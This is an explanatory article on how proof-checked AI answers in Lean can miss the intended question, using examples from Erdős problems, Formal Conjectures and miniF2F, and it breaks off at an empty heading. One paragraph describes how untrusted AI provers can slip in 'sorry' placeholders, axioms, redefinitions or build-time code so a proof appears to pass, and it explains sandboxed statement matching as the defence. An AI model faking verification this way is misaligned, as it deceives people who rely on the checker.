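# Gaps between formal specifications and intended questions in proof-checked AI answers

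## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves open

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Mathematicians and software engineers write these proofs with a proof assistant, which stores the definitions, helps with the writing and sends the result to a small program called the proof checker. AI systems can now write formal proofs too, so people who do not trust an AI could require a formal proof with each answer and trust only the checker.

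This idea appears in earlier writing on AI safety. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page originally on the website Arbital, raises it at the end of a dialogue about an AI that only answers questions. In the final design, the AI may only send a verifier proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (the usual axioms of mathematics) of theorems that people chose beforehand, and the verifier returns a single bit. The sceptic concedes that this might work, but objects that people rarely know exactly which theorem they want.

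An asker has a question Q, in everyday or ordinary mathematical language. A formalizer, human or AI, writes a formal statement φ that is supposed to mean the same as Q. A prover, usually an AI that nobody has reason to trust, supplies a proof of φ or a refutation, which is a proof that φ is false. The proof checker accepts or rejects what the prover supplies. If it accepts a proof of φ, then φ follows from the axioms. The checker does not establish that φ means the same as Q, so the asker may still not have an answer to Q.

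### Lean, its kernel and its library

Lean is a widely used proof assistant and programming language. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, and its use soon spread to mathematical proofs. In Lean, a proposition is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof is an object of that type. For instance, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author claims. A small component called the kernel checks this mechanically.

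*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), compares a finished proof to a certificate in cryptography. The search for the proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable because a small independent program checks its output. The notes put the main kernel at about 8,000 lines of code, while another set of lecture notes, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, puts it at a couple of thousand. Either way, it is small enough for people to inspect.

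The kernel works from the rules of Lean's logic and three standard axioms. One treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians build new objects by declaring old ones equal, as when they construct the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The third, the axiom of choice, supplies an element of any non-empty collection without specifying which. Users can add their own axioms, including false ones, and a command lists the axioms a given theorem depends on.

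That list also shows whether a proof is unfinished. A user who wants to state a theorem before proving it writes "sorry" in place of the proof, as *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for beginners, does with the theorem that 2 equals 2. Lean converts each "sorry" into an axiom, so it appears in the printed list. Without the list, a "sorry" is easy to miss. Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a proved theorem, and *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the marks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma whose proof is a "sorry".

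Most work in Lean builds on a shared library called Mathlib. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* counts 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in it in July 2026, about 16,600 more theorems than Freer and Subramanian counted in March. The definitions matter more than the theorems to someone asking a question, because each word in a formal statement, even a one-line statement, stands for a definition that rests on others. A reader who misunderstands any of these definitions will misread the statement.

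### Four links between a proof and an answer

A checked proof of φ answers Q only if all of the following hold:

1. φ is faithful to Q, which is to say that it means what the asker meant.
2. The theorem that the prover proved is the trusted φ, and not something that resembles it.
3. The checker is sound: it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms.
4. The formal world fits the actual one, so that what holds of the objects in φ also holds of the things the asker cares about.

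No program can certify faithfulness by itself, because Q is not in a formal language and the program cannot compare it with the formal statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". A proof of that formula would not be a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, including the Riemann Hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Experts also make mistakes, and readers have found unfaithful statements in published collections of open problems.

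An untrusted prover can deliver a proof of something other than φ in several ways. It can leave a "sorry" in a lemma or add an axiom, so that it has proved φ only under an unproved assumption. It can redefine the natural numbers or their operations, so that a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem states something else. Code that runs while Lean builds the file can even insert a theorem that the kernel never checked. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code. Freer and Subramanian write that a language model may not intend to deceive anyone but will still find workarounds that make the code compile, so the same precautions apply.

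The strictest of those precautions is a tool called comparator, which does statement matching. The asker, or someone the asker trusts, writes φ in a separate challenge file. Comparator builds the prover's code inside a sandbox, exports the proof, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks whether the theorem is the same as the one in the challenge file. The Lean manual lists human error in the challenge file among the things a user must still take on trust. Statement matching prevents the prover from changing φ, but it can't detect that φ was wrong from the start.

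Soundness depends on the checker's software. Lean has had bugs, as the Hindustan Times notes, and the main protection is to have several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Provers can also add to what the asker has to trust. In Lean, a proof can use compiled code for a long calculation, which can run 10,000 times faster than the kernel, but the proof then depends on the whole compiler. Lean marks such theorems with an additional axiom, and comparator cannot check them.

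The fourth requirement, that the formal world fit the actual one, takes no extra work in pure mathematics, because the formal objects are the subject. It matters when Q concerns a program, a machine or a substance. For example, Freer and Subramanian describe a model of Cedar, an authorization language at Amazon Web Services, in 1,700 lines of Lean, with 5,700 lines of proofs about it. The version in production is a different program, written in 15,700 lines of Rust. The proofs hold for the Rust program only so far as it behaves like the model, and Amazon runs 100 million tests a night to compare the two. The work on the model was worthwhile, since it uncovered four bugs that ordinary testing had missed. But the link between the theorems and the product still depends on tests, which are weaker evidence than proof.

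Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a similar checklist in November 2026. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, he asks of any proof "checked in Lean" whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. These questions cover faithfulness, statement matching and soundness. He doesn't ask about the actual world, which isn't necessary for theorems of pure mathematics.

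### How a formal statement can miss the question

A formal statement φ that doesn't faithfully capture the intended question Q can still be useful, depending on how φ relates to Q and whether the prover proves or refutes φ. For example, suppose the asker wants to know whether every prime number greater than 2 is odd. The answer is yes, because any even number greater than 2 is divisible by 2 and so is not prime.

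| φ compared with Q | Example of φ | If the prover proves φ | If the prover refutes φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Every prime above 2 is odd | Q is true | Q is false |
| Weaker (Q implies φ) | Every prime above 10 is odd | Q stays open | Q is false |
| Stronger (φ implies Q) | Every prime is odd | Q is true | Q stays open |
| Incomparable (neither implies the other) | Every odd number above 2 is prime | Q stays open | Q stays open |
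| Vacuous (the assumptions never hold together) | Every prime equal to 4 is odd | Q stays open | Cannot happen |

The stronger version fails at 2 and the incomparable one fails at 9, but neither failure is relevant to the asker's question. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the vacuous example, a theorem named "primes_are_odd" that the kernel accepts. The theorem cannot fail in any case because no prime equals 4.

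Calling φ "weaker" or "stronger" than Q helps an asker only if someone can establish the implication between them without first proving or refuting either statement. In classical logic, a false statement implies everything and a true statement follows from anything, so once the truth of φ and Q is known, at least one of them trivially implies the other.

Real misformalizations are harder to spot than these. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes a theorem from calculus, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, and gives three versions in Lean. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and contains its boundary points.) The faithful version assumes that the set is non-empty, which the English sentence leaves out. The second version omits that assumption, which makes it too strong and therefore false, because the empty set is compact but has no point at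 which a maximum could occur. Refuting this version would not show whether the intended theorem is true. The third version swaps the order of two phrases. It says that for every y there is some x at which the function's value is at least as great as at y, whereas the theorem requires a single x that works for every y. The third version is trivially true, since x can be y itself. A check for vacuity would not catch the error, because the assumptions can be satisfied.

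The paper also warns that such errors spread when other proofs use the bad statement as a lemma. The danger depends on whether the statement has been proved. A statement that the kernel has accepted is a theorem, so citing it cannot make a later proof invalid, even if its name is misleading. The harm is that people misread the later results too. A false statement that enters a library behind a "sorry" is worse, because anything can be proved from it.

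Vacuity can also be hard to see. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes a project that formalized a paper on building every elementary function from a single operation. Two of the corollaries depend on an assumption that nobody in the project has shown to be satisfiable. The project properly labels them as conditional, and mathematicians often prove results that rest on an open conjecture. But an asker who saw only that the kernel had accepted the proofs would not know that the corollaries might be vacuous.

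Sometimes the asker's question concerns an argument and not its conclusion, as when a teacher wants to know whether one step in a student's proof is valid. *FaithSieve* (2026), a method for grading proofs with the help of Lean, has to deal with the possibility that a strong prover will establish the step's conclusion, or some broader claim, by a different route and miss the student's mistake. The formal statement is then true, and may be a fair translation of the sentence the student wrote, but its proof doesn't show whether the student's step is valid.

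### Subtraction that stops at zero

The natural numbers in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction on them never goes below zero. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. Suppose someone asks, "Is there a number n below 5 with n − 5 = 0?" The ordinary answer is no, because only 5 satisfies the equation. But a formalizer who declares n to be a natural number and copies the rest symbol by symbol gets a statement that Lean can prove. For n = 3, ordinary subtraction gives −2 but Lean's gives 0, so the equation holds, as it does for every n from 0 to 4.

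This φ is weaker than Q because Lean's natural-number subtraction gives 0 whenever ordinary subtraction gives 0 or a negative number. The proof is correct, but the asker learns nothing from it.

The same convention can make a true claim refutable. "For every n, n − 1 is less than n" holds for all ordinary numbers, but in Lean's natural numbers it fails at n = 0, where 0 − 1 is 0. Here φ is stronger than Q, because Lean's n − 1 is never smaller than the ordinary n − 1, so it is harder to keep below n. A prover would return a correct refutation of φ, and an asker who took it as an answer to Q would believe something false about arithmetic.

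Both statements are easy to repair, but the problem is harder to notice, because the two kinds of subtraction can look identical on the page. The formalizer can restrict the second claim to n ≥ 1, or can mark the numbers as integers, which restores ordinary subtraction. A Lean user explains in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of the community's discussions, that marking one of the two numbers is enough, since Lean then converts both before it subtracts. *Natural numbers*, from Lean's older documentation, proves 5 − 10 = 0 as a theorem, and a few lines earlier passes 3 − 5 to a function that expects an integer, where it means −2.

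Division follows a similar convention. On natural numbers, 21 / 5 is 4, because Lean discards the remainder, and 5 / 0 is 0. For real numbers, Mathlib sets both x / 0 and the logarithm of 0 to 0. Its basic derivative operation also returns 0 where a function has no derivative. Freer and Subramanian explain that Mathlib can therefore include a version of the school rule that the derivative of x^p is p·x^(p−1) with no conditions. The square root (p = ½) has no derivative at x = 0, but the equation is still true there because both sides are 0 by convention. A second version in Mathlib, which states that the derivative exists, requires x to be non-zero or p to be at least 1.

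The reason for these choices, which look perverse to newcomers, is that a function in Lean must return a value of the stated type for every input. The alternative is to attach to each division a proof that the divisor is not zero. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a user who had been assuming that any formula for an integral concerns an integrable function asked whether the convenience is worth it. Jireh Loreaux replied that the community is convinced it is, despite the "possible misinterpretation", and that no invalid proofs result. He is right about the proofs, but whoever reads the statement has to avoid misinterpreting it, and when an AI writes both the statement and the proof, there may be nobody reading the statement.

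### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that an artifact meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification is the right one. Freer and Subramanian similarly separate whether a proof matches the stated theorem from whether that theorem is what its author meant. A proof checker does verification, but it does not establish that the formal statement is faithful to the intended question or that the formal world matches the actual one, which are both matters of validation.

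A small program in Freer and Subramanian's notes shows how far a formal specification can be from the intended question. The program decides whether to grant a request, given a list of decisions that are each "allow" or "deny". It answers deny if the list is empty or begins with a deny. If the list begins with an allow, the program drops that entry and looks at the rest. Freer and Subramanian prove in Lean, by induction, the safety property that a deny anywhere in the list always produces the answer deny. The theorem is true and the proof is sound, but the program also answers deny when every entry is an allow, because it drops them all and reaches the empty list.

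The program as printed never allows anything. It discards each allow until it reaches a deny or the end of the list, and it returns deny in both cases. Freer and Subramanian call it toy code, and it works as an illustration of proof by induction. As an access system, it would lock everybody out, even though its key safety property has a machine-checked proof. The specification lacks a second requirement, that a list with at least one allow and no deny should produce allow.

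No proof could have supplied that requirement, because it comes from what people want an access system to do. Freer and Subramanian recommend reviewing definitions and statements separately from proofs, having someone other than the author read the formal statement, and proving a few simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right. For this program, it would have been enough to try proving that a list whose only entry is allow produces allow, because any attempt to prove it fails.

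## Erdős problems and the Formal Conjectures library

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them only a sentence long. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, and AI developers now use the unsolved ones to test their provers. Because an unsolved problem has no known answer, nobody can detect an error in its formal statement by comparing the prover's result with the correct one.

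Google DeepMind maintains the largest source of formal statements for these tests, an open library in Lean called Formal Conjectures. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes it, counts 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are solved problems. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, mostly simple facts that test whether the definitions behave as they should. Erdős problems account for 3,424 of the total. Each entry gives the English text as a comment above the Lean text, and an open conjecture has a "sorry" where the proof should go.

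People wrote the early entries by hand, but most of the recent submissions come from contributors working with AI tools. A human reviewer who knows both Lean and the subject checks every submission. Contributors have still had to fix 291 misformalizations.

### Three levels and six types of error

The paper sorts these errors into six types, grouped into three levels by where the errors arise. At the translation level, the English is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer mistranslates it. At the underspecified level, the English is accurate but leaves something out. At the source level, the English itself differs from what its author intended.

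| Type | Level | What goes wrong | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Translation | Lean parses the text differently from how the formalizer meant it | 9 (3%) |
| Semantic | Translation | A Lean type or operation differs from its ordinary namesake | 103 (35%) |
| Misrepresentation | Translation | The formalizer drops a hypothesis or uses the wrong quantifier or connective | 140 (48%) |
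| Implicit conventions | Underspecified | The source relies on a convention that it does not state | 23 (8%) |
| Reporting | Source | The wording changes as later texts repeat it | 15 (5%) |
| Mathematical | Source | The source contains a genuine mistake | 1 (0.3%) |

The formalization of Problem 1054 had a syntactic error. The problem is whether a certain ratio f(n)/n reaches arbitrarily high values as n grows. The formalizer put a closing parenthesis after "= ∞" instead of before it, which turned the Lean statement into the claim that f(n)/n is itself infinite for infinitely many n. A ratio of two ordinary numbers is never infinite, so that version is false for a reason unrelated to the problem.

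Subtraction that stops at zero is one semantic trap, and the definition of a polynomial with only odd coefficients is another. The polynomial x² + x + 1 should qualify, but Lean assigns a coefficient to every power of x, and those above the degree are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the first definition, so any theorem that assumed such a polynomial would have been vacuous.

The formal statement of problem 944 put the quantifiers in the wrong order. The problem is whether a graph with certain properties exists for every pair of numbers k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1. The formal statement fixed the set of vertices first, so it required a suitable graph on every set of vertices, including sets that are far too small.

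An unstated convention made the website's version of Problem 128 vacuous. The problem asks whether a graph with n vertices must contain a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least n/2 vertices has more than n²/50 edges. An induced subgraph keeps every edge between the chosen vertices. The website said only "subgraph", and an ordinary subgraph may leave out all the edges, so no graph satisfies the assumption. The paper acknowledges that this could also count as a reporting error, because Erdős wrote "induced subgraph" in a 1993 paper.

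A clearer reporting error affected a draft of problem 918, about an infinite graph that needs a very large infinite number of colours. Erdős and András Hajnal wrote in 1968 that certain smaller pieces of the graph should need at most countably many colours. A 1969 paper by Erdős omitted "at most", and the draft followed the 1969 wording. The ambiguity was noticed only after AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's automated prover for Lean, and readers of the website had found trivial solutions.

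The single mathematical error is in problem 728. The original problem was to find whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. For any ε below 1, a = b = n is a trivial solution once n is large, because both products equal n!·n! and 2n exceeds n + C log n. The corrected version takes ε to be small and adds an upper limit, so that a + b exceeds n by at most the order of log n. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that an AI-generated solution was the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original wording allowed such trivial solutions.

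Of the fixed errors, 87% arose in translation. That share probably makes the sources look more reliable than they are, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed. A Lean expert can spot a misplaced parenthesis without knowing the subject, but noticing that Erdős left out a condition requires knowing what he meant to ask.

### Conditions that the English leaves out

Erdős problem 7 is the question of whether the moduli of a covering system can all be odd. A covering system is a finite list of congruence classes that together contain every integer, such as 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6 and 7 mod 12. Open Problem Garden's *covering system* states the conjecture that no covering system has moduli that are all "odd, distinct, and greater than 1".

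A formalizer can easily forget the last condition, because no mathematician would use modulus 1. But 1 is odd, and every integer is 0 mod 1, so if the formal statement doesn't exclude modulus 1, a list with that single class satisfies it. A prover can then prove the formal version of a famous open problem in a line or two of Lean. Because φ is weaker than Q, a valid proof of φ leaves Q open. Whether the error counts as a misrepresentation or an implicit convention depends on whether the English text mentioned the condition.

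The problem also becomes trivial if either "distinct" or "finite" is dropped. If moduli can repeat, the classes 0, 1 and 2 mod 3 cover every integer. If the system can be infinite, one can go through the integers one at a time and give each its own class with a new odd modulus. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) summarize the problem as asking for a covering system with moduli "odd and greater than 1", without mentioning that the moduli must be distinct, but they say that the Lean statement is authoritative.

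Several attempts to formalize problem 978 showed that its English statement needed more hypotheses. The original question was whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values f(n) that are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. The revised question requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime power p^(k−2) divide every value of f.

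Two of these conditions are needed to rule out cases where the answer is trivially no. If k is 3, a value qualifies only if no prime divides it, so it must be 1 or −1, and a polynomial of degree 3 takes those values only finitely often. If p^(k−2) divides every value for some prime p, no value qualifies. Bloom regularly adjusts the wording on his website in response to such findings, so people who never use Lean benefit too.

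Questions whose answer is a value are also difficult to formalize. Suppose the prover must fill in the answer to "1 / 2 × 2 = ?". Lean infers the type of the numbers from both sides of the equation, so the prover can answer 1, as a fraction, or 0, as a natural number, and give a valid proof of either. The answer 0 is possible because natural-number division rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. The library therefore fixes the type of the answer in advance. Even then, Lean cannot check whether an answer is informative. If the task is to find the smallest n with some property, the prover could answer with an expression that means "the smallest n with that property".

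### Using provers to audit statements

DeepMind runs AlphaProof on new submissions before they enter the library and regularly on the statements already there. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to refute each statement, and people inspect any proof or refutation it finds. According to *Formal Conjectures*, these inspections mainly reveal misformalizations. An unexpectedly short proof of an open conjecture is a good reason to reread the statement, and so is a refutation of an easy special case, which suggests that a definition is wrong.

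This kind of audit can detect an error only if the error makes the statement easy to settle. An audit of 100 statements drawn at random from the library, excluding open conjectures, also found errors of other kinds. Using manual checks, checks by language models and the record of later fixes, the auditors found 14 unfaithful statements, which they regard as a lower bound. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but remained valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four could not be proved as stated, and only three had become weaker than the intended claim.

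AlphaProof refuted none of the 100 statements in ten runs at each of two search budgets, so it did not reveal what was wrong with the four unprovable ones. An asker who relied only on automated attempts would have missed most of these errors.

### Problem 124 and its two versions

At the end of November 2025, the AI company Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 by itself, with a proof in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) opened a Zulip discussion titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, where Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right before everyone got too excited.

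The problem concerns lists of distinct bases d ≥ 3 for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The numbers allowed for each base are those whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1, which are the sums of distinct powers of the base. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most one allowed number from each base.

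The library's current page, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, lists two versions as separate theorems. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed the harder one in 1996. It allows only powers from d^k upwards, for some fixed k ≥ 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The easier one, which Erdős alone posed in 1997, also allows d^0 = 1. Aristotle proved the 1997 version because the formal statement followed its text.

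The extra 1s make a big difference. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list of all their powers in increasing order begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. By Brown's criterion, if such a list begins with 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive integer is a sum of distinct entries.

To check the condition, let N be the next entry. For each base d, the powers already listed add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the next power of d. Since D is at least N, this sum is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least N − 1, as the criterion requires. In the harder version the 1s are missing, so the total can fall short by a fixed amount and the argument no longer works.

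Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. He compared its difficulty to that of competition problems and added that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He also objected to reading much into the problem having been open for 30 years, because he doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody had noticed until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on it.

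The formal statement matched what Erdős wrote in 1997, except for an unintended extra hypothesis that Aristotle's proof never used. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, though Bloom found it strange that the 1996 paper did not mention the easy argument. If Erdős did miswrite the problem, the error was in the source; otherwise there was no error. Either way, a reader who took the announcement to cover the 1996 problem would have been mistaken.

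### The Aletheia study

Misread questions also occur outside Lean. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model, the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open on Bloom's website (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and its built-in verifier checks them in ordinary language too, without a formal proof checker. It returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct.

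Human mathematicians graded them but could not give a definite verdict on 12, some because the question was open-ended. They found 137 of the remaining 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 correct as written. Only 13 of those 63 answered the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 answered a misreading of it, often a trivial one.

Most misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Nobody had told Aletheia which definitions the website uses, so it would choose a valid but unintended one. Some misreadings came from errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question that the website had copied accurately from a 1995 paper, but outside experts established that Erdős had misstated the question there.

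In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a discussion started by Asher (2026), Kevin Barreto, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote that he had pushed for translating the solutions into Lean. His colleagues decided against it because of the effort needed to check the formal statements. Joseph Myers observed that Lean could have helped separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones, but would have helped less in deciding whether what they proved was interesting.

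Feng and colleagues go further and write that formal verification cannot help with misread problems at all. This is right about checking proofs, but writing the formal statement can help. Problem 978 became clearer because formalizers had to decide what it meant.

### Why proofs cluster on wrong statements

Even if only a small proportion of formal statements misstate the intended problem, they can account for most of the proofs that a prover finds. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 formal statements of open problems are wrong. Suppose also that the prover proves half of the wrong statements, because errors often make a problem trivial, but only 1% of the correct ones, because they are hard. Then 50 of its 59 proofs would be of wrong statements.

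The prover then proves 50 of the 100 wrong statements and 9 of the 900 right ones. All 59 proofs are valid, but 50 of them, about 85%, are of wrong statements. In general, if w is the share of wrong statements, p the chance of proving a wrong one and r the chance of proving a right one, the share of proofs that are of wrong statements is wp / (wp + (1 − w)r).

| Wrong statements (w) | Chance of proving a wrong one (p) | Chance of proving a right one (r) | Proofs that are of wrong statements |
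|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 34% |

The effect is worst for the hardest problems, whose solutions would also make the most news. It weakens as provers improve, because they solve more of the correctly formalized statements. Auditing the statements with provers beforehand lowers p, because it removes errors that are easy to exploit, and reading the statements carefully lowers w.

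Of Aletheia's 63 correct solutions, 50 (79%) were misreadings, close to the figure in the first row. The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because the misreading in the Aletheia study was often the solver's, but the mechanism is similar.

The first row describes the current library poorly. DeepMind made modest attempts with three AI systems on 100 open conjectures drawn at random from the library, and the systems solved none. If ten of those statements had been wrong and half of the ten provable, the systems should have found about five proofs. Earlier reviews and automated attempts had presumably removed most of the easy mistakes. The remaining errors are likely to be subtler and may surface only when a stronger prover is used.

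### Reviewing statements before anyone tries to prove them

In an earlier experiment, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in the library, rather than a careful selection, and resolved nine. *Formal Conjectures* describes these as nine Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count seven, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. The system settled only a variant of problem 138. The answer to problem 741 depends on which technical meaning of "density" is used. The system refuted the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third.

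The formal statements in FrontierMath Erdős, which the research organization Epoch AI released in September 2026, were reviewed before the AI systems started work. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his website, looking for those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The formal statements of 50 came from Formal Conjectures. Where the library offered several versions, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. Where the problem was vague, he chose the question that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Epoch produced the other 18 statements by autoformalization, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. Comparator then ensured that the AI systems proved exactly the statements they had been given.

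Bloom is unusually well placed to check formal statements for faithfulness, since he has studied the history of these problems and knows which trivial readings to rule out. The checking is less thorough for the 50 borrowed statements. The paper describes Bloom choosing among versions of these, but mentions a faithfulness check only for the 18 new ones. The borrowed statements depend largely on the library's own reviewers and audits.

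The first results suggest that the review worked. If 10% of the 68 statements had been wrong and half of those had been easy to prove, each AI system should have solved three or four, but four of the five systems solved none. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two within the budget of $300 per problem and three more in further attempts. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, including some solved outside Epoch.

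Bloom also wrote informal accounts of Astra's five solutions, so readers can compare each result with the original question. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks about sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that N must be at least some fixed multiple of 2^n. Astra refuted this by showing that such sets exist with N below any fixed multiple of 2^n, however small. This contradicts the conjecture as Erdős meant it and doesn't rely on an odd case such as modulus 1.

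## miniF2F and the measured accuracy of autoformalization

Competition problems have published wordings and answers, so researchers can use them to measure how often autoformalization goes wrong. The usual source is miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from textbooks and competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the American contests AMC and AIME. Each problem has an English version and a Lean version. Half the problems form a test set, and the other half form a validation set that developers may use while building a system.

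For years miniF2F served mainly to score provers. A tester gives the prover the Lean statements, the kernel checks the proofs, and the score is the percentage of statements with an accepted proof. No one has to grade the proofs by hand, so scores are easy to produce and compare. But the scoring doesn't use the English versions, so a prover gets full credit for proving a Lean statement that is easier than the competition problem.

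### How far the two versions differed

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, examined all 488 pairs of English and Lean statements from the perspective of an AI system entering the competitions. Such a system has to read the English problem, write its own formal statement and prove it, and it deserves credit only if the theorem matches the original problem. The English and Lean versions did not match for more than half of the problems, and about 40% of the Lean statements contained an error. The revision changed over 300 of them.

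Some English texts omitted a condition or gave a wrong solution. The main faults in the Lean statements were these:

| Fault in the Lean statement | Test set (244) | Validation set (244) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 40 | 48 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 |
| Unprovable | 13 | 3 |

A simplified statement might leave out part of the task, add a helpful assumption, or cover only non-negative numbers when the problem concerns all real numbers. An excessively simplified statement has a substantially different goal from the original problem.

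One excessively simplified problem asks for the distance between the two points where the parabola y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean statement takes real numbers a, b, c and d, assumes that (a, b) and (c, d) lie on both curves and that a ≠ c, and concludes that √((a − c)² + (b − d)²) = √10. The proof is short. Both a and c solve x² + x − 1 = 0, whose roots differ by √5. Since both points lie on the line, b − d = −(a − c), so the distance is √(5 + 5) = √10.

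The formalizer had already turned the geometry into algebra. The statement also assumes that there are two different intersection points, so proving it does not show that the curves meet twice. The corrected version defines the two curves as sets of points in the plane and assumes that a point lies on both exactly when it is A or B. It doesn't assume that A and B differ, so the prover has to prove that too.

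Some of the other corrections are more debatable. A 1990 AIME problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The original Lean statement assumed that no denominator is zero, and Ospanov and colleagues removed that assumption because they considered it extra help. But the equation has no ordinary meaning if a denominator is zero, so the English problem arguably already includes the assumption. In the corrected version, the prover must rule out cases that exist only because Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

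A definition in Mathlib made another statement unprovable. The problem gives ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The formalizer wrote the cube root as r to the power 1/3, which in Mathlib differs from the usual real cube root when r is negative. For example, (−8)^(1/3) is 1 in Mathlib instead of −2. The equation therefore gains negative solutions, for which r³ + 1/r³ is negative and so cannot equal 5778. The revision includes a Lean proof that the original statement fails for such an r.

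The corrected set has a simplified version, which includes the answer in the statement, and a competition version, which requires the prover to find the answer or choose it from the contest's options. People checked both versions, but at least one of the statements printed in the paper still has an error. The options for an AMC problem include 0, 1 and log₂ 5, but the Lean statement lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. A prover can still prove the statement because the right answer, 2, is on both lists.

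### From English to proof

The highest published accuracy for translating miniF2F into Lean was 97%, by a model called Herald, and a good prover of the time could prove about 70% of the Lean statements. If both figures were right and independent, the two steps together would succeed on about 68% of problems, but the measured rate for one such pair of translator and prover was 35.2%.

The table shows results on the test set for a translation model called Kimina with two provers. The last column gives full credit for simplified problems but none for excessively simplified ones.

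| Version of miniF2F | Prover | Proofs that Lean accepts | Proofs that also earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kimina-Prover | 60.2% | 35.2% |
| Original | Goedel-V2 | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, simplified | Kimina-Prover | 62.3% | 58.6% |
| Corrected, simplified | Goedel-V2 | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition | Kimina-Prover | 56.1% | 52.0% |
| Corrected, competition | Goedel-V2 | 65.6% | 61.5% |

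On the original set, about four in ten of Kimina-Prover's accepted proofs earned no credit. This loss arose mainly where the benchmark's English differed from the competition problem, and it nearly disappears on the corrected set. Translation errors cannot explain most of it, because human experts had selected translations that were faithful to the benchmark's English. A fully automatic system would probably have scored lower without experts to select its translations.

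The paper's abstract compares 70% on the corrected set with 40% on the original. When the same prover, Goedel-V2, is used on both sets, the figure rises from 49.2% on the original to 69.7% on the corrected set.

Provers that start from the Lean statements do worse on the corrected set because many of the problems are harder. Goedel-V2 proves 82.0% of the original test set, but only 74.2% of the simplified version and 72.5% of the competition version, even though it can now prove 8 of the 13 test statements that were previously unprovable.

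### Language-model judges

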